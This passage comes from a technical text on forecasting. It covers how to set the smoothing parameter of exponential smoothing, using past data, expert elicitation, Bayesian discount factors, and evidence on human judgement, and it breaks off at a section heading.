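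The geometric spacing keeps the number of regressions small. Getting the memory length wrong by a given ratio harms the forecast about equally at any length, so a few steps cover everything from three weeks to more than a decade. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain limits on the data and the coefficients, the combination's average daily squared error can exceed that of the best original model only by an amount that becomes negligible over time. They prove a similar bound relative to the best memory length on the list.

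The test ran from January 2019 to mid-January 2021 and included the first pandemic lockdown, when demand fell within days. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors in megawatts:

| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown | Afterward | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven original forecasts combined | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| Best single memory, chosen in hindsight | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
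| All 23 forecasts combined | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

Overall, the full combination reduced the error by 35% compared with combining only the original forecasts. Most of this reduction came from correcting the forecasts rather than from mixing memories. A single regression with the right memory would have achieved about nine-tenths of it, but nobody could have known the right memory in advance. Mixing regressions with different memories removed the need to choose one and lowered the error by a further 5%.

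The comparison favours methods that learn from new data, since the original models were fitted only to data up to 2018. All the methods also used actual temperatures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. On two other datasets the gain was below 0.5%. The original forecasts there made nearly the same errors, so the regressions had few differences between them to use.

### What past data cannot settle

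Using the setting that worked best on past data assumes that change will continue at its past rate. If the shop scores all its forecasts from week 6 to week 20 together, the best α on the grid is still 0.8, even though 0.4 was the best of these values in the last ten weeks, because the one jump in week 8 outweighs everything that followed. The shop can't tell from a single jump how often to expect another. If such jumps come every few months, a high α is sensible, but if this one happened because a competitor closed for good, a lower α would suit the coming year better.

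More data doesn't remove the difficulty. In the French test, the best single memory length was about 1,000 days before the lockdown and 44 days during it. Extra years of daily data from before March 2020 would only have made the forecaster more confident in the longer memory.

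## Choosing the setting from expert knowledge

Past sales don't show whether the shop's competitor has closed for good, but the owner may know. Such knowledge matters most when there are few data. As Gardner (1983) noted in *Evolutionary Operation of the Exponential Smoothing Parameter*, testing settings on past data may have little value when a series is short or its behaviour changes. A new product has no history, so the starting level and the setting both have to come from other sources. Even a long record is a poor guide to a change that is known but not yet in the data, such as a large contract that ends next month.

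Asking an expert for α rarely works. A sales manager knows how quickly customers change their habits, but α also depends on how noisy the figures are and how often the shop records them. A weekly α of 0.2 has the same memory as a daily α of about 0.031, and few people can make that conversion by intuition. It is better to ask the manager about the sales themselves and calculate α from the answers.

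### Four questions and their conversions

The table gives four questions for a monthly series, with example answers and the settings they lead to.

| Question | Example answer | Smoothing | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long until an observation is worth half as much? | 6 months | α = 0.11 | 17 (matched) |
| How far does the level usually move in a year, compared with the monthly noise? | About the same distance | α = 0.25 | 6 (best) |
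| When did the present regime begin? | 10 months ago | Restart from that month | At most 10 for now |
| What lag can the decision tolerate? | Half of a lasting change, after 3 months | α of at least 0.21 | At most 6 |

A **half-life** of h periods gives λ = 2^(−1/h). For a half-life of six months, λ is 0.891, α is 0.109 and the matched window is 2/0.109 − 1, or about 17 months.

The wording of this question matters because an expert may compare two single figures, one new and one old, and judge which is a better guide to today's level. In the local-level model, a figure that is k months old estimates today's level with variance 1 + kq, in multiples of the noise variance, so on its own it is worth half as much as a new figure when k = 1/q. If the expert means this by "six months", q is 1/6 and α is 0.33, three times the value above. An old figure's weight in the forecast halves much sooner,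 because the newer months have already supplied most of the information it could add. It is safer to ask, "How many of the latest months should count for as much as everything before them?" The answer is the half-life h, since the newest h observations carry half the total weight.

**Yearly movement.** Let r be the standard deviation of the level's change over a year divided by the standard deviation of the monthly noise. The sum of twelve independent monthly changes has twelve times the variance of one change, so q = r²/12. If r is 1, q is 1/12, and the formulas for the local-level model give α = 0.25 and a best window of six months. If r is 0.5, they give α = 0.13 and twelve months. If r is 2, they give α = 0.43 and three months.

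Experts don't think in standard deviations, so we can ask for a range that would contain the yearly change in level in about two years out of three, and take half its width as the standard deviation. We also have to make sure the expert is describing changes in the level, not in individual sales figures. Even if the level never moved, two monthly figures a year apart would typically differ by 1.4 times the noise. If the expert described that difference, we would enter 1.4 for r and get α = 0.33 for a series that needs no forgetting. Asking the expert to compare one year's average with the next is safer, because noise alone makes the averages differ by only 0.4 times the monthly noise.

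**The present regime.** This answer gives a starting point for the data instead of an α. Suppose the regime began ten months ago and α is 0.11. A forecast that includes data from before the change gives 31% of its weight to the old regime. Restarting at the change and rescaling the weights removes that share and leaves an effective sample size of nine. The window can start at ten months and grow to 17 as data arrive. If the change was small, the old data may still be worth keeping, as the thresholds for cutting data showed. We should also ask whether the change is complete, because if customers are still switching from the closed competitor, the level is still rising and a forecast based on the last ten months will lag behind it.

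Whoever uses the forecast can say how much lag is tolerable, though they may know little about the series. If the forecast must cover half of a lasting change within m periods, the half-life can be at most m, or the window at most 2m. With monthly data and m = 3, α must be at least 0.21, or the window at most six months. If the concern is a trend, we can use the steady shortfall of b/α, where b is the rise per period. A planner who can tolerate a shortfall of 25 units when sales rise by 5 a month needs an α of at least 0.2.

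Meeting a limit on lag can add little to the forecast error. If the half-life of six months is right for the series, raising α from 0.11 to 0.21 increases the one-step error variance by only 2.6%. But the planner may also want a steady forecast, where noise gives the level a standard error of at most a quarter of the standard deviation of the monthly noise. That requires an effective sample size of 16, so α can't exceed 0.118. No α meets both this requirement and the lag limit, so the planner has to relax one of them.

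### When the answers disagree

An expert could easily give both of the first two answers in the table for the same series, even though the first gives α = 0.11 and the second gives α = 0.25. The best response is to restate each answer in terms of the other question and ask again. A half-life of six months implies that over a year the level moves only 0.4 times as much as the monthly noise. A yearly movement equal to the monthly noise implies a half-life of 2.4 months. Many people will see at once that they believe only one of these statements.

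If the expert compared single figures when choosing six months, the half-life answer becomes α = 0.33, much closer to 0.25. If the level changes in rare jumps, one answer may describe the quiet months and the other the average over many years. In that case, smoothing with a low α and intervening when a jump happens may work better than any constant setting.

If the disagreement remains, we can compare what each choice would cost. The table shows how far the one-step error variance would be above its minimum:

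| α used | If the half-life answer is right | If the movement answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0% | 9.6% |
| 0.165 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.5% | 0% |

The middle value is the geometric mean of the other two, √(0.109 × 0.25). Using it makes the forecast at most 2.4% worse, so getting the answers to agree exactly isn't worth much time. Asking more questions is more worthwhile when the answers differ by a factor of five or ten.

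### The discount factor as information lost

Bayesian forecasting has its own way to turn a judgement into a setting. As in the Kalman filter, each observation reduces the variance of the estimated level, and the variance then grows again because the level may move. Mike West and Jeff Harrison wrote the standard textbook on these methods, which also cover trends, seasonal effects and regressions.

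The forecaster has to specify how much the variance increases each period. *Discounting*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, calls this the most difficult quantity to elicit in practice. In models with several components it is also ambiguous, because different choices can describe the same series. Ameen (1984), in *Discount Bayesian models and forecasting*, introduced a class of models to overcome such problems. These models use a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. If the variance is C after the latest observation, it is C/δ before the next one. With δ = 0.9, uncertainty about the level grows by 11% in a period, and with δ = 0.5 it doubles.

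If we define information as 1 divided by the variance, the discount factor δ is the share of information that survives from one period to the next, which an expert may be able to judge. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, gives the example of losing 10% of the information in a year. The discount factor is then 0.9^(1/2), or about 0.949, for half-yearly measurements and 0.9997 for daily ones. A loss of 10% a year means a half-life of 6.6 years, which is slower forgetting than the percentage may suggest, so it is worth checking the half-life with the expert.

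The paper advises choosing a δ slightly below the one the judgement implies, to keep the model flexible. This is consistent with the earlier finding that setting α too low is the riskier mistake. The paper also suggests taking δ from previous studies, as the squared correlation between the levels in adjacent periods. This works only if the correlation is conditional on the data so far, because the raw correlation between successive levels of a long random walk is close to 1 whatever the right δ is.

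For a simple level, the discount factor is the forgetting factor. We can measure information in observations, so that each new one adds 1. If the forecaster starts with no information, the total after one observation is 1. Discounting keeps a share δ of that, and the next observation brings the total to 1 + δ, then 1 + δ + δ², and so on towards 1/(1 − δ). Each new observation's weight in the estimate is its share of the total, which tends to 1 − δ. This limit is α, so in the long run δ plays the same role as λ. With δ = 0.8, the weights on successive observations as they arrive are 1, 0.56, 0.41, 0.34 and 0.30, falling towards 0.2. Smoothing with rescaled weights gives the same values.

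This also gives the nominal memory, 1/(1 − λ), a meaning. With λ = 0.8, the forecaster knows the level as precisely as if five observations had come from a constant level. The effective sample size is higher, at nine, because it includes only the error from noise, not drift.

Discounting differs from the local-level model with a fixed q in two ways. First, it adds more drift when the variance of the level is large, so it assumes a faster-moving level at the start of a record. The second observation gets a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.51 under a fixed q of 0.05. Second, in forecasts several periods ahead, dividing the variance by δ again for every period makes the uncertainty grow exponentially. With δ = 0.8, the variance of the level twelve weeks ahead would be 2.9 times the noise variance, compared with 0.8 times if each week added the same amount. *Discounting* recommends calculating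 the increase for the next period and adding that same amount for each later period.

A model with several components can have a separate discount factor for each, as in *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018). An expert can then specify that the level of sales changes quickly while the Christmas peak stays much the same, which isn't possible with a single α.

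### Widening the uncertainty at a known event

If the shop's owner hears that a competitor will close next week, raising α permanently is the wrong response, because the level may jump once and then behave as before. *Subjective intervention in formal models* (1989) argued that successful forecasting needs models that users can adjust for events the existing model doesn't cover. A discount factor makes such adjustments easy, because the forecaster can lower it for one period and then restore it.

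In *Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Modeling*, Vrotsos and West (2024) modelled yearly economic growth in 16 countries from 1960 to 2003 with a discount factor of 0.95. To allow for German reunification, they lowered it to 0.50 for 1990 only in one version of the model, for Germany and 13 other countries that reunification might have affected. They compared this version with one that assumed no effect. The study shows how to make the adjustment but does not measure how much it improves forecasts. A recession in the early 1990s also made the effect of reunification hard to isolate.

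For a simple level, a discount factor of 0.5 is a mild intervention. With α = 0.2, the shop's information is worth five observations, and halving it raises the weight on the next week's sales from 0.2 to 1/3.5, or about 0.29. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) uses a much stronger intervention in its model of visits to the Fox News website. When a monitoring test signals a change, the discount factor drops from a baseline between 0.9 and 0.99 to 0.1.

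Asking how far the level might move is easier than choosing a temporary discount factor. Suppose the owner thinks the closure could typically move weekly sales by 8 units in either direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. The possible change then has a variance of 8²/4² = 4, in multiples of the noise variance. Adding this to the level's usual variance of 0.25 before the new week's sales arrive gives 4.25, so the new observation gets a weight of 4.25/5.25 = 0.81. With no further intervention, the next weights are 0.46, 0.34 and 0.28, and they continue to fall toward the usual 0.2.

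If the owner had done this before week 8, the forecast for week 11 would have been 59.1, compared with 54.9 without the intervention and 59.8 after a full restart. The forecast for week 8 would still have been 50.25, too low by 7.75, because widening the uncertainty speeds up learning after the event but doesn't predict its effect.

To improve the first forecast, the owner also has to judge the direction of the change. Suppose the owner expects an increase of 6 units, give or take 4. The forecaster adds 6 to the level and 4²/4² = 1 to its variance. The forecast for week 8 is then 56.25, which misses by only 1.75. By week 11 the forecast is again 59.1, so nearly all the benefit comes in the first weeks. The same method works for a new product. If an expert expects weekly sales of 40, give or take 8, and the noise is 4, the expert's guess counts for a quarter of an observation and the first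 week's sales get a weight of 0.8.

Gardner cites advice to make such adjustments inside the smoothing method. If someone corrects only the published forecast, the method still compares new sales with the uncorrected forecast, so an expected jump counts as forecast error. For recurring events, such as an annual promotion, Gardner describes another method that estimates a separate effect, much like a seasonal effect.

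Intervening for an event that has no effect makes the forecasts noisier for a while. If the shop uses the wider variance and the level only drifts as usual, the error variance is 37% above normal after one week, 18% after two and 10% after three. That is a modest loss of accuracy in return for protection against a jump of 8 units, but too much to accept every month. According to *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter on forecasting, people's adjustments take time and can make forecasts worse. Writing down the event, its date and the expected effect beforehand lets the shop check later whether the owner's interventions improved the forecasts.

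### Combining the judgement with forecast errors

Once some data arrive, the forecaster can combine the expert's judgment with evidence of which setting fits best. The expert's answer can serve as a prior, a starting set of probabilities for the possible settings, which the forecaster then updates using the forecast errors.

The scale of the prior matters. Since a discount factor lies between 0 and 1, *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021) uses a beta distribution, a flexible family on that range. The simplest beta distribution makes all discount factors equally likely, which favours short half-lives. It gives a 50% probability to a half-life of less than one period and only 11% to a half-life of more than six. Spreading the probability over the logarithm of the half-life, or of α, is closer to how people express doubt. For example, an expert who says "six months, but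 it could be three or twelve" is describing a factor of two in each direction.

Suppose this expert's prior is the one in the table below. Each month, the forecaster records the one-step error for every half-life on the list. After n forecasts, each prior probability is multiplied by

(average squared error)^(−n/2),

and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. This is the likelihood used earlier to estimate α, with the same assumptions. To isolate the effect of the length of the history, the example has the same average squared errors after 12 months as after 120.

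| Half-life (months) | α | Prior | Average squared error | After 12 months | After 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 5% | 137 | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 25% | 134 | 43% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.11 | 40% | 146 | 41% | 1% |
| 12 | 0.056 | 25% | 179 | 8% | 0% |
| 24 | 0.028 | 5% | 250 | 0% | 0% |

After 12 months, the six-month half-life has a factor of (134/146)⁶ = 0.60 relative to the three-month one, just enough to cancel the expert's preference for the six-month one. Averaging the logarithms of the half-lives gives 4.2 months, or α = 0.15. After 120 months, the factor is 0.006 and the expert's opinion hardly matters. The average is then 2.9 months, or α = 0.21. The forecaster can use the averaged α or run all five forecasts and weight them by their probabilities.

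If an expert can judge α to within a factor of two about two times in three, that judgement is roughly as accurate as an estimate from two matched windows of data, which is 36 months if α is 0.11 and 15 months if it is 0.25. The expert's relative error is about ln 2, or 0.69. The estimate's relative error is its long-record standard error divided by α, which simplifies to √(N/n) for n observations and a matched window of N. The two errors are equal when n is about 2.1N. This is only a rough guide, because the formula is least accurate for short records, but it explains why judgement about slow-moving series stays useful for years.

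The calculation counts the same evidence twice if the expert based the opinion on the same sales figures. It also goes wrong if the record contains a jump with a known, one-off cause. For example, the shop's errors up to week 10 would pull almost any prior towards a high α. The forecaster should intervene for the jump before updating the prior with the errors.

Software usually doesn't include a prior for the discount factor. *exdqlm* (2026), a package for forecasting quantiles, lets users set the factor or choose the value with the best forecast score. *Dynamic linear models with adaptive discounting* (2023) estimates the factor as data arrive by minimising the one-step forecast error. Both approaches make sense with a long record, but with only a year of monthly sales, the expert knowledge they leave out may be more informative than the data.

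### What the conventional values assume

Many forecasters use a conventional value instead of asking an expert or searching past data. Gardner's 1983 paper quotes a textbook recommendation of 0.1 to 0.3 for α and notes that such values were widely used although their validity was questionable. Similarly, as late as 2017, Zhao and Zhou wrote in *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning* that the choice of window size in machine learning depended mainly on heuristics.

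We can work out what each value of α assumes about the level. The last three columns show how far the level would typically move in a year if that α were best, as a multiple of the noise in one observation:

| α | Half-life (periods) | Monthly data | Weekly data | Daily data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

These amounts are believable for monthly sales. For daily data, even α = 0.1 implies that the level typically moves by twice the daily noise over a year and that a week-old observation has lost half its weight. The convention uses the same values of α for every sampling interval, so it can't be right for all of them.

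The convention does little harm, though, when the best α is within its range. If the best α is between 0.1 and 0.3, using 0.2 raises the one-step error variance by at most 2.8%. The increase is 8% if the best α is 0.03 and 79% if it is 0.73. Gardner's paper includes a real series whose best α is well above this range. The series is strongly autocorrelated, and he forecast it with Brown's trend method. The mean squared error was 356 with α = 0.1, 224 with α = 0.2, and 156 with a method that adjusted α automatically and kept it between 0.7 and 0.9 for most of the series.

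Bayesian forecasters have a different convention. Both *Discounting* and the clinical trials paper give 0.9 to 0.99 as the usual range for the discount factor. For a simple level, this corresponds to α from 0.1 down to 0.01 and a matched window of 19 to 199 observations. The two conventions share only α = 0.1. They may differ partly because Bayesian models often have many coefficients, which can require a longer memory. The clinical trials paper notes that a discount factor of 0.9 may be too high for half-yearly data and too low for daily data.

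A one-year window is better justified, but only if the series is seasonal. Otherwise, choosing it is just another guess about how fast the level drifts. In the local-level model, a year is the best window when the level typically moves in a year by about 1.7 times the standard error of the year's average. That is half the noise in a single month for monthly data, and about a quarter of the noise in a single week for weekly data. A manager who expects sales to move much more than that in a year should use a shorter window, and one who has seen them stay steady for a decade can use a longer one.

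## How well people choose smoothing parameters

Someone choosing a smoothing parameter can judge from past figures how much of the movement is noise. They can also use what they know about the process behind the figures, as the shop's owner does on hearing that a competitor has closed. Most experiments test only the first skill, because participants know nothing about the series they see. Only one of the studies below asked people to choose α itself, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks.

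### Choosing α itself

In *Judgmental selection of parameters for simple forecasting models*, Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025) compared how well people and algorithms choose the parameter for simple exponential smoothing. They say this use of judgement has been neglected and describe their experiment as a first step. They found that judgement could improve forecast accuracy, but that people also showed anchoring bias.

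Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their answers toward a number they see first. Yasseri and Reher, in *Fooling with facts*, found this bias across several unrelated tasks in a large online experiment. Feddersen's (2024) literature review, in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, says that the anchor in forecasting may be the latest observation, the mean of the series or an earlier prediction. A default α on the screen could also act as an anchor when people choose the parameter.

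We can estimate how much such an anchor would increase forecast error. We assume that a manager would otherwise choose the best α, but that a default on the screen pulls the choice halfway toward it on a ratio scale. If the best α is 0.4 and the default is 0.1, the manager picks 0.2, and the one-step error variance in the local-level model is 11% above its minimum. If the best α is 0.1 and the default is 0.4, the manager again picks 0.2, but the error variance is only 2.8% above its minimum. A low default is therefore the more harmful anchor, because setting α too low is riskier than setting it too high.

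### Choosing a model from a chart

*Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment on a related choice, in which people chose among four kinds of exponential smoothing: the simple version, a version with a damped trend, and each of these with a seasonal pattern added. The 693 people who completed the experiment included 487 students and 90 forecasting practitioners. Each worked through 32 monthly series, with five years of data for fitting the models and a sixth year held back for testing.

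About half the participants picked a model from a list after looking at its forecasts. The others ticked boxes to say whether the series had a trend or was seasonal, and the software drew the forecasts of the matching model. The benchmark was the model with the lowest AIC, the information criterion described earlier. The table uses the same scaled error as the earlier test on pharmaceutical sales.

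| How the model was chosen | Percentage error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.5 | 1.104 |
| By AIC | 24.6 | 0.971 |
| By one person, from a list | 23.5 | 1.031 |
| By one person, with tick boxes | 23.3 | 0.982 |
| Average of the AIC forecast and one person's | 22.9 | 0.930 |
| Average of AIC's two best models | 23.1 | 0.921 |
| Average of all four models | 22.0 | 0.985 |
| Average of five people's choices, with tick boxes | 21.7 | 0.903 |

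Individuals beat AIC on percentage error, but random choice also did slightly better than AIC, so that measure is weak evidence of skill. On scaled error, AIC was clearly better than random choice. People using the tick boxes nearly matched AIC, while people choosing from a list did worse. Both groups picked the worst of the four models less often than AIC did.

Averaging forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing well did. For 90% of participants, combining their forecast with AIC's gave a lower scaled error than AIC alone. Groups of five almost always beat AIC on every measure, and increasing the group size beyond 20 brought no further gain. But averaging AIC's two best models, with no human involved, gave most of the same improvement, and groups of five were only 2% better than that average.

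Differences in skill between participants explained less than 1% of the variation in scaled error, while differences between series explained about 80%. Practitioners did better than students only when they used the tick boxes, and then only by scaled error. Showing people the AIC values or the model's fit to past data also made little difference.

This is only indirect evidence about α, because the software estimated every smoothing parameter and the participants never saw one. They could also judge whether a forecast's shape was believable, since a seasonal forecast goes up and down and a trend slopes. But the forecast from simple smoothing is always a flat line, so the user can judge only its height. After the shop's tenth week, that height is 54.9 with α = 0.2 and 60.0 with α = 0.8.

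In *Forecast Selection and Representativeness*, Petropoulos and Siemsen (2023) turned the human habit of judging shapes into a statistical rule that selects models whose forecasts look representative of the series. The rule improved accuracy in their tests. Because it judges shape, we expect it to help less with choosing α for simple smoothing.

### What people see in noisy data

De Baets and Harvey (2020) ran an experiment with 191 participants, reported in *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models*, and found that the models people chose forecast more accurately than the average of all the models' forecasts. People chose better when the models differed more in quality and the data contained less noise. Choosing between neighbouring values of α is usually harder, because their forecasts are almost equally accurate and a series that needs smoothing is noisy by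 definition. People probably can't see such small differences on a chart, but missing them does little harm to the forecast.

Larger mistakes may follow a pattern. Feddersen's review describes an experiment by Kremer and colleagues (2011) in which people who forecast by eye overreacted to recent observations in stable series and underreacted in unstable ones, as if their α were too high for stable series and too low for unstable ones. In the local-level model, someone who effectively used α = 0.3 for every series would have an error variance 8% above the minimum where the best α is 0.1, and 31% above it where the best α is 0.7.

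Another experiment in the review supports the same conclusion. MBA and PhD students forecast artificial series whose level sometimes changed. They detected the changes more slowly than exponential smoothing did, but they also saw patterns in pure noise and extrapolated them.

A chart of past forecasts may make this worse. Feddersen cites a case study of a British pharmaceutical company in which some managers disliked models that left noise unexplained. In exponential smoothing, that preference would favour a high α. With α = 1, the line of past forecasts is the data shifted one period to the right, which can look like an excellent fit even when the forecasts are poor.

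A table may be safer than a chart for choosing smoothing parameters. Armstrong and Collopy (1998) review 47 studies in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* and report that people forecast more accurately from charts when a series had a trend, but from tables when it had none. Simple smoothing suits series without a trend.

### Technical training

Training in forecasting methods doesn't seem to solve the problem. Carbone and colleagues (1983), in *Comparing for Different Time Series Methods the Value of Technical Expertise*, had experts and people with limited training forecast 25 series using Holt and Winters' seasonal smoothing, a filtering method, and the Box–Jenkins procedure, in which the analyst selects an ARIMA model for each series. Technical expertise, individual analysis of each series and judgemental adjustments to the forecasts all added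 little accuracy compared with running the methods automatically. When people with limited training used the methods, the two simpler ones were significantly more accurate than Box–Jenkins.

Armstrong and Collopy note that the participants' adjustments tended to make the forecasts worse, and that the participants knew only each series' title and dates. The experiment therefore tested technical skill and chart reading. It is poor evidence against asking a sales manager about customers, because no participant had that kind of knowledge.

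The 1983 results are more consistent with the 2018 experiment than they first appear. In 1983 people changed the forecasts directly, so they could introduce errors of any size. In 2018 people could only choose among four reasonable models, which limited how much a bad choice could hurt accuracy. Choosing α from a sensible range limits the harm in the same way.

### Expert knowledge written as rules

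If experts choose inconsistently, a forecaster can write down their reasoning and apply it consistently to every series. Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, recorded five forecasting experts as they worked and turned what they learned into 99 rules. The rules combine forecasts from four methods: repeating the last value, a straight-line regression, and Holt's and Brown's versions of smoothing with a trend. The weight on each method depends on 18 features of the series, such as past jumps or an unusual last observation.

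Some of the rules set α for Brown's method. For the short-range forecasts, they work as follows:

1. Start with α = 0.7 and multiply it by R², the share of the variation in the data that a straight line explains.
2. Subtract 0.2 if the last observation is unusual.
3. Add 0.1 if the recent trend is unstable.
4. If R² is above 0.9, add 0.1 for past jumps in the level, and another 0.1 if known causes push the series in the direction of its recent trend.
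5. If the result is outside the range from 0.2 to 0.7, use the nearer limit.

For the shop's first ten weeks, R² is 0.63, so α would be 0.44 with no other adjustment. That happens to be close to the best value in the following ten weeks, but Collopy and Armstrong wrote the rules for annual data and a method that includes a trend. R² is also a crude measure of noise, because every departure from a straight line lowers it, including lasting changes in the level.

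Collopy and Armstrong calibrated the first version of the system's rules on 36 annual series, then tested the system on 90 others in three batches, recalibrating the rules between batches. Its median percentage error was 13% lower one year ahead, and 42% lower six years ahead, than that of an equally weighted average of standard methods. The final rules also did better on all 126 series together, but 90 of the 126 had by then been used to calibrate them. These results are for the whole system and don't show whether the rules for α contributed anything.

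Gardner (1999), in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, tested whether such a system was necessary by applying one method, damped-trend smoothing, to all 126 series and comparing it with two rule-based systems. The second system, by Vokurka and colleagues (1996), identified the features automatically and had a version that let a user choose the method. The table shows median percentage errors. For the 90 series, these are weighted averages of the medians in the three batches.

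| Method | 126 series, all six years | 90 series, one year ahead | 90 series, six years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped trend for every series | 7.8 | 2.8 | 14.8 |
| Collopy and Armstrong's rules | – | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| Vokurka and colleagues' rules | 10.5 | 3.6 | 17.0 |
| The same system with a user's choice | 8.4 | 3.5 | 15.5 |

The damped trend beat Vokurka and colleagues' rule-based system, with or without a user's choice. It was slightly more accurate than Collopy and Armstrong's rules one year ahead, but clearly less accurate six years ahead. Gardner concluded that it was difficult to call either rule-based system consistently more accurate than the much simpler damped trend.

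Part of the damped trend's success came from Gardner choosing parameters that minimised the average absolute error. When he minimised squared errors instead, the error across all 126 series rose from 7.8% to 9.0%, which is worse than the system with a user's choice. He also used his judgement to remove seemingly irrelevant early data from 16 series, but this lowered the error by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

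### Knowledge of the process

In a later chapter, also called *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) divide the judgement in these systems into forecasting expertise and domain knowledge (knowledge of whatever produces the series). Domain knowledge seems to matter more. In the 1992 tests, the rules had 23% less error than the equally weighted average when Collopy and Armstrong could say which way known causes were pushing the series, and about the same error when they couldn't.

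Even this was a weak test of domain knowledge. Collopy and Armstrong themselves judged the causes, often from titles as vague as "Company Data". When they worked independently on 36 series, they agreed 81% of the time. Series with obvious causes may also be easier to forecast by rules for other reasons.

Studies of people at work give stronger support, though they concern forecasts rather than smoothing parameters. Feddersen describes one in which knowing the product made practitioners' forecasts significantly more accurate, but knowing only the industry did not. In another, experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical method on steady series and better on highly variable ones, perhaps because they knew what caused some of the variation.

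People also act on poor information. In an experiment that Feddersen reviews, participants kept adjusting forecasts in response to rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time and didn't indicate how large the change would be. An expert's story about the market is therefore more useful when it includes a date, a reason and a rough amount.

Armstrong and Collopy conclude that judgement works best as an input to a statistical method, less well as a separate forecast, and worst as a revision of a statistical forecast. Choosing α from knowledge of the process uses judgement as an input, which is encouraging. But none of these studies tested whether someone who knows the product chooses a better α than someone who sees only the data.

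### Safeguards when people choose

These results suggest several precautions, most of which researchers have tested on other forecasting choices but not on α:

| Precaution | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the default and the software's estimate until people have answered | People anchor when choosing α | Hiding the numbers reduces the bias |
| Collect separate answers from about five people and average them | For choosing models | For choosing α |
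| Average the result with the statistical choice | For forecasts from chosen models | For choosing α |
| Ask about features of the series instead of a technical setting | For trend and seasonality | For half-lives and the other questions to experts |
| Ask people who know the product | For forecasts | For choosing α |
| Give untrained users few controls | For adjusting parts of a forecast | For smoothing parameters |

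The last row comes from Feddersen's own experiment with Walmart sales data. Showing users how a forecast was built from its trend, seasonal cycles and special events reduced harmful adjustments. Letting them adjust each of those parts separately led to the most harmful adjustments. A screen with sliders for several smoothing parameters could have a similar effect.

Hiding the default matters most when several people answer. Suppose five people each misjudge α by about a factor of two, in random directions. The errors partly cancel, so the geometric mean of their answers is typically off by a factor of 1.4. But if a default four times too low pulls every answer halfway toward it, the mean will be about half the right value however many people the forecaster asks.

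Asking people for their own forecast first has a drawback, because they then anchor on it. Armstrong and Collopy describe an experiment in which participants made a forecast, saw a statistical one and then combined the two. They gave too much weight to their own forecast, even after learning how inaccurate it had been. But in De Baets and Harvey's second experiment, the 161 participants followed good models more readily as they gained experience. It is still safer to average the forecasts by formula with weights fixed in advance, and equal weights are a reasonable start.

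For example, suppose the group's answers average α = 0.1, the software estimates 0.4 and the best value is 0.2. Used alone, the two settings give error variances 5.3% and 6.3% above the minimum. Averaging their forecasts reduces the excess to 0.7%, and using the geometric mean of the two settings, 0.2, removes it. The benefit is this large only because the two errors are in opposite directions. If both values were too low, averaging would do no better than using the higher one alone.

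Asking five people about every product would be expensive, so Petropoulos and colleagues suggest using groups only for products that are both important and hard to forecast. For the rest, it is cheaper to choose the parameter statistically or use one setting for similar products, and the experiments give little reason to think that one person looking at a chart would do much better.

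## Checking and revising the setting in use

Once a setting is in use, the forecast errors are the main evidence of whether it still suits the series. If α is too low, the errors come in long runs of one sign, and if it is too high, they tend to alternate in sign. Both patterns are hard to see when the setting is only moderately wrong.

### Correlation between neighbouring errors

In the local-level model, each forecast error has two parts: the gap between the level and the forecast, and the noise in the new observation. Smoothing closes a fraction α of the gap, so the rest carries over into the next error with the same sign. It also adds a fraction α of the noise to the forecast, which enters the next error with the opposite sign. If W is the variance of the gap, in multiples of the noise variance, the correlation between neighbouring errors is

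((1 − α)W − α)/(W + 1).

This is called the lag-one autocorrelation. The one-step error variance is W + 1, so W follows from the earlier table for q = 0.05. With the best α of 0.2, W is 0.25 and the two effects cancel, so the correlation is 0. With α = 0.1, W is 0.316 and the correlation is (0.284 − 0.1)/1.316 = 0.14. With α = 0.4, W is 0.328 and the correlation is −0.15.

When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from n errors has a standard error of about 1/√n. The last column shows how many errors it takes for the expected correlation to equal two standard errors:

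| α used (best is 0.2) | Lag-one autocorrelation | Error variance above the best | Errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 82% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 23% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 5% | 204 |
| 0.4 | −0.15 | 6% | 171 |
| 0.8 | −0.38 | 38% | 28 |
| 1 | −0.49 | 64% | 17 |

Detecting an α of half the right size therefore takes about 200 observations, which is almost four years of weekly data or 17 years of monthly data. With that many observations, the estimate exceeds two standard errors only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 400 observations. The pattern is also hard to see on a chart. With normally distributed errors, an error has the same sign as the previous one 54% of the time with α = 0.1 and 45% of the time with α = 0.4.

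With two years of monthly data, α could easily be half or double the best value even if the forecast errors look uncorrelated. The mistakes in α that are hardest to detect also reduce accuracy the least. As when choosing α, it helps to pool similar products, as long as they don't all rise and fall together. Nine products with 24 errors each give 216 errors to check.

The correlation is the sum of the products of each error and the one before it, divided by the sum of the squared errors. For the shop's errors in weeks 2 to 10, with α = 0.2, it is 0.56. With nine errors the standard error is 0.33, so the correlation is less than two standard errors from zero.

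### Tracking signals

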